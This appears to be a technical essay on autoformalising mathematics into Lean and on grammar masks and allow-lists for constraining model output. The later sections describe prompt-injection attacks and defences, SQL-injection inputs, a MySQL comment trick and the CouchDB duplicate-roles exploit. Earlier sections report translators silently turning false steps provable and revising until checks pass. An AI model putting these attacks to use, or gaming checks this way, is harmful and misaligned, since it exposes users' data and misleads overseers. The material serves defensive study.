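The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number x satisfies the hypothesis h, 3^x = 5. Lean can therefore prove the theorem, and could also prove it with 52 in place of 51. If x were a real number, h would have a solution, about 1.46, and 3^(x + 2) would be 9 × 5 = 45, so the claim would be false.

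### Library conventions

Lean needs a value for the zeta function at 1 and for other expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In most such cases Lean and Mathlib use 0, so a word-for-word translation of a true claim can be false.

| Expression | Value in Lean | True claim that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 in the real numbers | 0 | If a / b = 0, then a = 0. (Take a = 1 and b = 0.) |
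| 3 − 5 in the natural numbers | 0 | a − b + b = a. (Take a = 3 and b = 5, which gives 5.) |
| least element of an empty set of natural numbers | 0 | The least element of S belongs to S. (Take S empty.) |
| inverse of a matrix that has none | the zero matrix | A non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity. (Take the set whose only member is the zero matrix.) |

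Experienced users know these conventions and add conditions such as b ≠ 0 or b ≤ a. Mathlib's theorem about quotients states that a / b = 0 exactly when a = 0 or b = 0. Other readers easily miss these conventions. An AI agent that Zhang and colleagues built translated the matrix claim in the last row without requiring the matrices to be invertible. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10, and two model judges gave it 6 and 10.

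Undeclared names are another source of trouble. Lean has a setting called `autoImplicit` for names that a statement uses but does not declare. Consider

```
theorem below : ∃ y : ℤ, y < x
```

With the setting on, Lean adds x as an integer variable, so the theorem means "for every integer x there is a y less than x". Prover9 also treats free variables as universally quantified. With the setting off, Lean reports an unknown name. Mathlib keeps it off, but each project can set it either way. When it is on, a typo in a hypothesis can apply the condition to a new variable and leave the intended one unrestricted.

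### How many translations compile and how many are faithful

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found some drift in meaning in 19 per cent of the statements that one autoformaliser produced from graduate-level analysis. They do not name the system, so the figure is hard to compare with other results.

Zhang and colleagues tested an agent and several other systems on 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system translated only the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. There were no reference translations. An output was accepted if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three people then reviewed the agent's outputs that compiled but were not accepted, to see which were real mistranslations. Two newer models did the same for the other systems. The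 table gives percentages of all 227 statements.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled, rejected and confirmed as mistranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
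| Agent: GPT-5.2 with search, a draft translator and Lean | 87.2 | 57.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 83.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0 | 83.3 | 1.3 |

The two Kimina systems and StepFun faced only 217 of the statements, and GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two rows.

Most of the older systems failed mainly because their output did not compile. Working alone, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could compile its drafts and revise them in response to the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Compiler access therefore led to many more accepted statements, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that revises until the errors stop may end up with a statement that compiles but does not mean what was intended.

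One textbook statement gives two conditions under which a complex function g has a logarithm. The second is that g turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent's Lean version required this only of *some* loop at each point. A loop that stays at one point always meets that requirement, so the condition excluded nothing.

The agent's results were worse when it took more steps. With compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83 per cent of the statements that took one or two steps and 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements also take more steps, so a long run is a warning sign but not necessarily the cause of a bad result.

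GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better without any tools. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of their compiled translations, but the reviewing models classified only 4 of these as mistranslations. In the clearest case, Opus 5.5's translation was meant to count the different groups with n elements, but Lean compared them all using its standard multiplication on n elements, so the count came out as 1, which is wrong for n = 4.

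These results may overstate how well the newer models do. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it reviewed its own work. The review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human verdicts, and it didn't cover the translations that the judge had accepted. None of the 227 statements comes from current research, where the necessary definitions may not exist in Mathlib.

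### False claims that become true in translation

One proposed use of autoformalisation is to check a model's reasoning by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. This works only if a false step stays false in translation. To test whether it does, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and a theorem-proving model then tried to prove or refute every translation. They call it a silent correction when a system translates a false step into a provable statement.

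The theorem about 3ˣ = 5 comes from such a pair. For the correct step, whose answer was 45, the Kimina autoformaliser declared x a real number. For the altered step, which replaced 45 with 51, it declared x a natural number, making the false claim provable.

All four specialised autoformalisers in the test often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, made the most on the three harder problem sets. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made far fewer. Cornish and colleagues blame the training of specialised systems, which rewards statements that a prover can prove.

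They repeated the test with errors that a simple program inserted, for example by changing a number. On the harder sets, 9 to 11 per cent of Goedel's translations moved from refuted to proved. They take this as a sign that strong systems easily spot and repair such errors. Another cause may be that the program sometimes left a step true, as when it changed "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

The test can show that a system is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

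Whether a translator should correct a false statement depends on what the translation is for. Zhang and colleagues found that 9 of their 227 textbook statements are false as printed. One says that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset of X. It requires X to be Hausdorff, meaning that distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, but the condition belongs on Y. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both copied the error. For three of the other false statements, Opus 5.5 added the condition that makes the claim true. Someone building a library would want the corrected theorem. Someone checking the textbook would want the false one, because failing to prove it reveals the error. A translator can serve both by correcting the statement and reporting the change.

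### The Navier–Stokes proof

A Lean proof can also depart from the written proof while the theorem stays the same. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², which does not make the written argument correct.

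They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. N is the rate of change in a fixed direction, F is a given function and φ is the solution. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ by those of F:

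```
paper:  derivatives of φ up to order m  ≤  C · derivatives of F up to order m + 4
Lean:   derivatives of φ up to order m  ≤  K · derivatives of F up to order m + 5
```

The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is weaker and does not prove the inequality in the paper.

Counting powers of |k| shows why both can hold. F is a sum of waves whose frequencies k are pairs of whole numbers. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times |k| to the power −(m + 4). Solving the equation adds one to the exponent and taking m derivatives adds m more, which leaves |k|⁻³. The number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The Lean proof uses the same argument with |k|⁻⁴. The paper's inequality therefore follows from a short calculation,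 but the kernel didn't check that calculation, so a reader has to do it.

A second, larger difference concerns the bound on a pressure term. The paper states this bound in terms of the size of a velocity difference w, while the Lean bound also involves the gradient of w. The paper relies on a published theorem about singular integrals, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary estimate that requires an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the two bounds are hard to compare and that neither the paper's bound nor its proof appears in the code.

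They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof depends only on its own lemmas, so it would still be valid even if the corresponding lemma in the paper were false. But the code does not support the parts of the paper that it replaces. Mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, or to understand why the theorem holds, still need a referee to check the written argument.

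Calling this a mistranslation assumes that the code should follow the paper line by line. OpenAI described the code as formalising the paper's results, which is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily take the description to include the lemmas. A system that searches for Lean proofs need not follow the paper, because it succeeds as soon as Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. If the paper contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from the paper.

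### A theorem about the limits of translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully, because removing ambiguity from mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

Their proof starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, where k is at least 9, and picks one of them, p. The author defines N as the least natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

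The remark is trivial if N exists. If every n gives an equation with a solution, the book has defined nothing, and in their view a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. So the translator has to find out whether N exists. Deciding whether a single equation of this kind has a solution is as hard as the halting problem. The translator must decide whether *some* n gives an equation with *no* solution, which adds another quantifier. They prove that no program can answer this for every p, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. Definitions with more alternating quantifiers lead to still harder questions, without limit.

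Retrying until Lean accepts a translation does not ensure that the translation means what was intended. For example, if p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. A translation can still define N with Lean's function for the least element of a set, which returns 0 for the empty set. Then N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell. Lean's `Nat.find` function is suitable for the second kind because it returns the least number with a property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists. A translator that had to use `Nat.find` could not produce its translation for x₁ + x₂ − n. In a real textbook, the author has normally shown that an object exists before naming it, or the proof is easy.

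It is also doubtful that a translator must know whether N exists. It could write "there is a least n for which the equation has no solution, and for r = 1/(n + 1) the identity holds". Bertrand Russell proposed this analysis of phrases such as "the least n" in 1905. The sentence has a clear meaning for every p and is false when no such n exists, so anyone who tries to prove it must prove that n exists. On this reading, the undecidable question is whether the sentence is true, and that was undecidable before anyone translated it. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author takes the existence of N for granted and does not assert it, so the new sentence claims more than the old one. But the author needs the added claim.

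A worst-case result also gives no estimate of how often ordinary translations fail. A careful reader can spot a missing condition that a set is non-empty, and that error has nothing to do with the halting problem. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote 454 translations for Zhang and colleagues, and the review of rejected outputs confirmed four errors. The theorem does count against promises of an automatic translator that handles every text and comes with a guarantee.

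### Automatic tests

With a prover, one can try to prove a statement, refute it, or derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. For four of the earlier examples, an ideal prover would return these results:

| Statement | Proof | Refutation | Contradiction in the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `evt_A`, the faithful version | found | none | none |
| `evt_B`, non-emptiness missing | none | found (K = ∅) | none |
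| `evt_C`, quantifiers swapped | found | none | none |
| `power`, with x a natural number | found | none | found |

A search for counterexamples catches `evt_B`, and a search for contradictions catches `power`. But `evt_A` and `evt_C` give identical results, so none of these tests can distinguish the extreme value theorem from a trivial statement.

A failed search for a contradiction also doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, because no program can decide consistency in general. It is better to ask for an example that satisfies them. For `evt_A`, the interval from 0 to 1 and the function f(x) = x satisfy the hypotheses. An example shows that a theorem is not vacuous, but it doesn't show whether a hypothesis was dropped or the conclusion is too weak.

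Another approach is to prove that two formal versions are equivalent. An unrestricted proof isn't enough, because any two provable statements imply each other. Lean can prove that `evt_A` holds exactly when `evt_C` does by proving each one and ignoring the other. A method called BEq therefore limits the proof search and requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. Zhang and colleagues applied a version of it to 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted. A human expert had also approved one translation in each pair. BEq proved 113 pairs equivalent, 67 of them written in clearly different ways, and left 70 undecided. An equivalence proof shows that one version is faithful only when the other is known to be. If the reference lacks a hypothesis, every version equivalent to it has the same fault.

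Mohammad and Sheikh try to check a translation without a reference version. In their method, a model writes "probes", statements that should or should not follow from the source, and Lean is then used to check which of them follow from the translation. They tested the method on Lean statements they had altered by fixed rules, and compared it with simpler checks. Each figure is the share of altered statements flagged when at most about 3 per cent of faithful ones were wrongly flagged.

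| Check | Altered statements flagged |
|---|---|
| Type checking | 11.4% |
| Failure to find a proof | 41.2% |
| Model judge | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2 per cent figure to type checking, but its detailed results attribute it to proof search.

The theory behind the probes has a flaw. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to an accepted reading of the source. By that definition `evt_C` is a faithful version of the extreme value theorem, since any two provable statements are equivalent. The probes have the same weakness. The expected consequences of the extreme value theorem are all true, and a true statement follows from any statement, so an unlimited prover could derive them all from `evt_C`. In practice the method can still flag `evt_C`, because its prover stops after 30 seconds and may not find a proof,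 so a stronger prover could make the test worse.

One of their examples is also wrong. A translation of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. They describe this as a change of convention that no probe can detect, but the monoid version is false, and a search for counterexamples could show this. One counterexample is the map from the natural numbers with addition to the set {0, 1} with the operation that returns the larger of two numbers, where 0 goes to 0 and every other number goes to 1. The map respects both operations, and only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 have the same image.

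### Model judges and human readers

A model judge can compare a Lean statement with the English text directly, which a prover cannot do. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with 95.7 per cent of the judges' acceptances, but found 13 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful.

As translators improve, a smaller share of a judge's rejections are correct. Suppose a judge rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 30 per cent of a system's translations are wrong, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are correct. If 1 per cent are wrong, only 8 per cent of the rejections are correct. This probably explains why so few of the rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were actually wrong. The judge also scored inconsistently, giving 4 points to GPT-6 Astra's translation of the faulty Hausdorff statement and 10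 to a nearly identical one by Opus 5.5.

Adding a judge can even let more errors through. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) studies systems that keep revising a translation until it passes every check. Suppose such a system returns a correct translation for 60 per cent of problems and a wrong one for 10 per cent, and a new judge misses 20 per cent of the wrong translations and rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones. By the paper's theorem, the new share of wrong results is between 0.2 × 10 = 2 per cent and 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 per cent, provided the system makes the same attempts in the same order. The share can rise because the system tries again after the judge rejects a correct translation, and a later attempt may be wrong and pass.

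Revision after a false alarm can also damage a correct translation. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, this happened when a system put progress with the prover ahead of the judges' objections and kept changes of meaning that the judges had already flagged.

A large project in 2026 shows how badly model judges can fail. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, and it had relied mainly on other models to check their faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, who examined it, could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

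All these studies measure the other checks against human judgement, but human readers make mistakes too. When three people reviewed the same 59 translations for Zhang and colleagues, pairs of them agreed on 76 to 91 per cent of them. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that lacked the condition a ≤ b and was false without it. A reader can catch such errors more easily by trying extreme cases, such as an empty set, b = 0 or a larger than b, and by looking up how each library definition handles them.

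In a translated textbook, every statement needs this kind of reading, because later readers may rely on any of them.

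## How much a syntactic filter is worth against errors and attackers

Reading a formal statement with care takes an expert's time, while a parser or compiler can reject a malformed one in a fraction of a second. Such a filter never discards a correct output if it accepts everything that the receiving program accepts, because a correct output has to be well-formed. Let a be the share of all outputs that are correct and w the share that are well-formed. Then

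```
share of accepted outputs that are correct  =  a / w
```

If 60 per cent of outputs are correct and 90 per cent are well-formed, 67 per cent of the outputs that pass the filter are correct. If 98 per cent are well-formed, the figure is only 61 per cent. Every correct output is well-formed, so the gain in percentage points can never exceed the percentage of malformed outputs, and a filter can add less when the model makes fewer syntax errors.

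### Discarding, retrying and masking

The formula describes a system that discards malformed outputs. A system that retries instead may do better or worse, depending on which problems produce the malformed outputs. Suppose a model always solves the easy half of a set of problems. On the hard half, 80 per cent of its outputs are well-formed and 20 per cent are correct. Overall, 60 per cent are correct and 90 per cent are well-formed, as before. Retrying until an output parses raises accuracy on the hard half to 20/80, or 25 per cent, and overall accuracy to 62.5 per cent. If the malformed outputs came from the easy half, retrying could raise overall accuracy to 70 per cent.

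The formula does not give the accuracy of masking either. Rescaling under a complete mask never lowers the probability of a well-formed string. So out of 100 outputs, the mask keeps the 60 correct ones and the 30 that are well-formed but wrong, and replaces the 10 malformed ones with well-formed text that may or may not be correct.

| Treatment of 100 outputs | Correct | Well-formed but wrong | No answer |
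|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the malformed ones | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Retry, with malformed outputs on the hard problems | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Apply a complete mask | 60 to 70 | 30 to 40 | 0 |

An incomplete mask can do worse than 60, as the TypeScript experiments showed when a strong model solved fewer problems under one.

The last column matters most for some users. A program that receives no answer can refer the problem to a person, but it will probably use a wrong formula if it receives one.

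### Filtering when models barely know the language

Filters helped most when models wrote poor Lean. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write 50 Lean translations of each exercise in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. They discarded those that failed to type-check and kept the remaining translation most similar to the others. This raised accuracy from 31.0 per cent for a single translation to 45.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from the type check, since picking at random among the translations that type-checked clearly improved on a single attempt, while picking the most typical translation without the check hardly did.

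The translator with the highest pass rate still isn't necessarily the most accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and method, the type-check rate had a correlation of 0.66 with human-judged accuracy, compared with 0.97 for the pass rate on BEq+, a variant of the BEq equivalence test. When GPT-4o translated statements from research projects without the surrounding file, 10.6 per cent of its translations type-checked and 1.5 per cent passed BEq+. So about one in seven of the translations that type-checked also passed BEq+, though BEq+ misses roughly half of the correct ones.

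Later systems use the compiler only as a first filter. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) translates English claims about a program into assertions that a computer can test. In its worked example, the compiler removes one of five candidates. Tests on random inputs then show that one of the remaining four can crash and that two are false of the program. The method still returns the best of the candidates that failed these tests, presumably because the program may be at fault.

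When a slow but reliable checker runs after a filter, the filter saves time without changing which results get through. *PROMISE* (2026), a system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, discards proof attempts that are empty, duplicated or implausible in form, or that cite the theorem they are meant to prove. Isabelle would have rejected the malformed and circular ones anyway.

### How much a compiler filters out in 2026

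Two benchmarks report enough detail to apply the formula to newer models. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested programs for factory machinery controllers, using eight models and four ways of prompting them, for a total of 9,632 results. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,006 programming-contest problems and asked for Rust programs and, separately, for formal specifications of what a correct program must do, written in the notation of Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code. The figures below are percentages, and those in the last column come from the formula.

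| Output | Correct | Passed the compiler | Correct among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control programs, all | 72.1 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Control programs, reference of 20 lines or fewer | 87.2 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Control programs, reference of more than 80 lines | 48.6 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Rust programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8 | at least 97.9 | at most 95.8 |
| Specifications by GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 69.0 | 82.8 |
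| Specifications by Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 42.1 |

The compiler could add at most two points to Sonnet 4.6's score on ordinary Rust. It added 26 points to GPT-5.5's score on specifications, because the models are much less familiar with Verus notation than with Rust. Even so, more than half of the Opus 4.7 specifications that passed the compiler were wrong.

A specification can also pass a much stricter check and still be wrong. In one problem, the task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program, a specification and a proof, and Verus accepted all three. But the specification required only that the result contain two numbers, so a program that always returned 0 and 0 would also have satisfied it.

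Models now rarely produce malformed output in familiar languages but often do in obscure ones. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) found parse or type errors in 27 per cent of GPT-4's attempts and 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on languages that programmers invented as puzzles. The model's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs more often ran and gave the wrong output than failed to compile, but in the rarest languages 70 to 100 per cent of attempts failed before they could run.

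*CangjieBench* (2026) found that about 83 per cent of GPT-5's failed programs in Cangjie, a little-used general-purpose language, failed because the model wrote the syntax of Python, Rust, Java or Swift. That share fell to between 28 and 30 per cent when the prompt included a grammar reference. A grammar mask could exclude all of these errors, but the model would still have to generate the right code instead.

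Mündler and colleagues found that few compilation errors in TypeScript are syntax errors, so a compiler rejects far more than a parser does. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 52,669 programs that failed to compile, written by seven mostly small or older models. Rust accounted for 23,416 and Java for 6,996. The persistent mistakes included undeclared variables, missing imports and simple type mismatches, all of which a context-free grammar allows.

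### Programs that run and give wrong answers

Once a program compiles, the remaining errors are crashes, time-outs and wrong answers. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-5, attempted 83 contest problems, and wrong answers were by far the most common failure. But for problems with no known fast method, *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) classified 44 per cent of failing test cases as crashes, 33 per cent as wrong answers and 23 per cent as time-outs. For problems with a fast method, wrong answers were the most common, at 47 per cent.

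Running a program reveals a wrong answer only if someone compares the right outputs at the right time. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a controller stores four bits, and each shift should move every bit one place along and add a new bit at the front. GPT-4o's program overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new bit filled all four places. A shift that should have turned 1111 into 0111 produced 0000. Two cycles later a reset set every bit to 0, and from then on the program's output matched the reference. Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty programs by five models, and comparing only the final outputs missed 98 of them.

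### The parse rate as a warning

A sudden rise in syntax errors can reveal a fault that other measures miss. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an earlier test of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 Python problems. In the first test, fewer than 1 per cent of each version's answers failed to parse. In the repeat, the rate hardly changed for the original model but rose to 63 and 67 per cent for the two versions with extra training. Fetanat could not find the cause.

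The worse-affected version's main score fell only from 96.7 to 94.0 per cent. For this score, a larger model judged the answers by reading them, and a problem counted as solved if the judge approved at least one of 32 attempts. The judge approved 61 per cent of that version's unparsable answers. When Fetanat ran the programs, none of the 70,239 unparsable answers from the three versions passed the tests.

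Nearly all the syntax errors in the worse-affected version involved an unmatched closing bracket, as in `range(1, len(numbers))):`. A Python mask would have blocked the extra bracket, and every finished answer would have parsed. That might have repaired many of the programs, but it would also have removed the sign that something was wrong with the model. An operator who uses a mask can still detect the fault by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step and looking for a sharp rise.

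### Grammars as allow-lists

A grammar can also limit the harm that a model's output can do. Suppose a model answers customers' questions by querying a shop's database, under a mask for this grammar:

```
Q ::= SELECT C FROM T | SELECT C FROM T WHERE C = N
```

C stands for a column name, T for a table name and N for a number. No rule produces `DELETE` or `DROP`, the SQL commands that delete rows and whole tables, so the model cannot write them even if an attacker wrote part of the prompt.

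But the grammar allows `SELECT salary FROM employees`. Restricting T to the names `products` and `orders` excludes that query, but still allows `SELECT address FROM orders WHERE customer = 18` when the person asking is customer 17. The shop could generate a new grammar for each customer, in which every query on `orders` must end in `WHERE customer = 17`. The grammar then contains the access policy, and the designer has to get it right. The database's own permissions can also enforce much of that policy, without depending on the model or the mask.

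A grammar that accepts every SQL `SELECT` statement would not guarantee that queries only read data. In the PostgreSQL database, a `SELECT` statement can call functions that change data, and `SELECT … INTO` creates a table. An allow-list therefore has to leave out every construct whose effects the designer has not examined.

Writing the allow-list in the prompt is much weaker. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested an application that fetches web pages for its users, where the attacker wants the server to open an address it should not. The prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. These instructions stopped four direct attacks on every model tested but did not reliably stop an indirect one.

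*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. An attacker who adapted to each reply eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to obey its instructions, but a plain program that scanned replies for the secret blocked every leak. The paper promotes a company's testing tool, and its task favoured the program, because searching for a known secret is easier than judging whether a query reads the right rows.

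### Input that must be a single literal

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A web application builds a query by joining its own text to something a visitor typed, and the visitor can type SQL. Suppose the application's part is `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id =` and the visitor supplies the rest. The input `17` returns one order. The input `17 OR 1 = 1` returns all of them, because 1 = 1 is true of every row. Both queries are grammatical, so a syntax check accepts both. Their trees differ:

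```
input: 17              input: 17 OR 1 = 1

     =                         OR
    / \                      /    \
  id   17                   =      =
                           / \    / \
                         id   17 1   1
```

In 2006, Zhendong Su and Gary Wassermann proposed a defence that uses the tree. Their tool marks where the visitor's text begins and ends, parses the whole query, and accepts it only if the marked text forms a complete unit of a permitted kind, such as a literal (a number or a quoted string). The input is the leaf 17 in the first tree, but in the second it starts at a leaf of the left-hand comparison and runs through the right-hand one, so no branch contains exactly that text. In tests on real web applications, the tool blocked every attack and no legitimate query.

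Parameterised queries, now the standard protection, achieve the same result by having the database parse the query with a placeholder in it. The database inserts the visitor's value only afterwards, when it can no longer change the parse tree.

Neither method checks whether the literal is the right one. A visitor who types `18` sees order 18, even if someone else placed it, unless the application checks who owns the order. Both methods also need a trusted template. If a language model writes the whole query after reading untrusted text, the query has no fixed part to protect from that text.

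### Answers limited to k values

Prompt injection is the corresponding attack on language models. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or bug report, and a model that reads the text follows them. A common defence uses two models, one that reads the untrusted text but cannot act and another that acts but never sees the text.

The acting model often needs some information from the text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, which they enforce with the structured outputs that AI companies offer. In their shopping agent, the reading model turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance.

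An answer that can take only k values carries at most log₂ k bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to tell the values apart. This limit holds even if an attacker completely controls the reading model.

| Permitted answer | Number of values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 |
| two such scores | 121 | 6.9 |
| 64-bit whole number | 2⁶⁴ | 64 |
| 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 |

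The bits add up over repeated answers, so fifty reviews with two scores each could carry 346 bits, enough for about 43 characters of text. This attack would work only if the acting model decoded the scores into words, which it has no reason to do, but Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists as a precaution. A type alone sets no limit, because an integer of unrestricted size could encode a text of any length.

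In three case studies (shopping, scheduling meetings and fixing bugs), the success rate of injection attacks fell to zero, but Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from their threat model. A fake review can still lead the reading model to return 10 for a poor product, and the acting model may then buy it. If a yes or no from the reading model decides whether a payment is approved, an attacker only has to change that answer. The restriction therefore protects a user only to the extent that every permitted value, even a wrong one, leads to an acceptable action.

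Typed answers can also leave out what the acting model needs. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) argue in *Twin Agent*, a later paper with several of the same researchers, that such systems often become much less useful or need a new design for each task. Instead of typed answers, they let the reading model send free-text hints of limited length. The reading model sees everything the acting model has done so far, so it needs to send only what is missing for the next step. A detector also screens each hint for injected instructions.

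Hu and colleagues report that in software-repair and tool-use tests, this design prevented injection attacks and completed more tasks than stricter separation. Its security depends on their observation that attacks on the strongest models now need long texts. A new attack that worked in one sentence would defeat the length limit, leaving only the detector. The security of a yes-or-no channel does not depend on how easily a model can be persuaded.

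### Safety rules for generated C

*AGDecode* uses constraints meant to prevent unsafe code, and its tests give a first indication of how well a mask can do this. In the tests, CodeLlama 13B, a 2023 model, wrote C functions with the decoder in speculative mode, which allows a token if the solver times out. At the lowest temperature, the solver rejected 1,803 of the 3,911 tokens it checked and confirmed only 1,196.

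Whether the model could recover from a rejection depended on what it had already written. If the solver blocked the bracket in `arr[0]`, the model could continue after `arr` with a test such as `arr == NULL`. If the model had begun with `*`, C's symbol for reading the value at an address, it usually had no safe variable to put next, so the program could not be repaired.

The function with the line `assert(arr)`, in which the solver allowed the model to read from the array, contains a vulnerability. Its read loop runs while `pos < arr_size - 1`. The size is an unsigned number, which cannot be negative, so for an empty array `arr_size - 1` wraps round to 4,294,967,295 on most computers, and the loop reads memory far beyond the array. The solver cannot detect the error because the rules do not track how long an array is. Nogueira and colleagues also found that model-written code often lacks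 this sort of check, omitting basic input tests and memory safeguards.

### Two parsers that disagree

An allow-list protects a system only if the checker and the receiving program read a string in the same way. Consider a filter that permits queries on `products` and ignores comments, which standard SQL writes between `/*` and `*/`:

```
SELECT name FROM products /*! UNION SELECT password FROM users */
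```

A parser for standard SQL skips everything after `products`, but MySQL executes the text in a comment that begins with `/*!`, so it also returns the passwords. Both programs accept the string, so comparing their error messages would not reveal the problem.

Apache CouchDB, another database, had a fault of this kind in 2017. A new user could send a JSON record that listed their roles twice:

```
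{"name": "eve", "roles": ["_admin"], "roles": []}
```

The component that checked the record used the last list and found no special roles, but the component that later granted permissions used the first list and made the user an administrator.

A system can avoid such disagreements between checker and receiver by parsing the original string, discarding it, and sending on a new string written from the tree. The new query contains no comment, and the new record contains one list of roles. With a mask, the designer can leave comments and repeated fields out of the grammar. For security, the checker's grammar should be narrower than the receiver's, although a narrow grammar may reduce accuracy.

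### The grammar engine as a target

Services that offer structured outputs let customers supply the schema or grammar, so the engine that compiles it handles untrusted input. Even a short pattern can take a lot of work to compile. The regular expression `(a|b)*a(a|b){29}` matches strings of a's and b's whose thirtieth letter from the end is an a. A deterministic finite automaton for this 16-character pattern has to track the last 30 letters, because any of them may turn out to be the thirtieth from the end, so it needs 2³⁰ states, more than a billion.

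Several published vulnerabilities come from simpler mistakes. XGrammar kept every compiled grammar in memory without a limit, so an attacker could exhaust a server's memory by sending many small requests, each with a different schema. Its developers fixed this in 2025, and later that year fixed a bug that let a grammar send the engine into endless recursion. In some versions of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, a single request with an invalid schema shut down the whole server. Such bugs let one customer interrupt the service for all the others, even if every mask the engine produces is correct.

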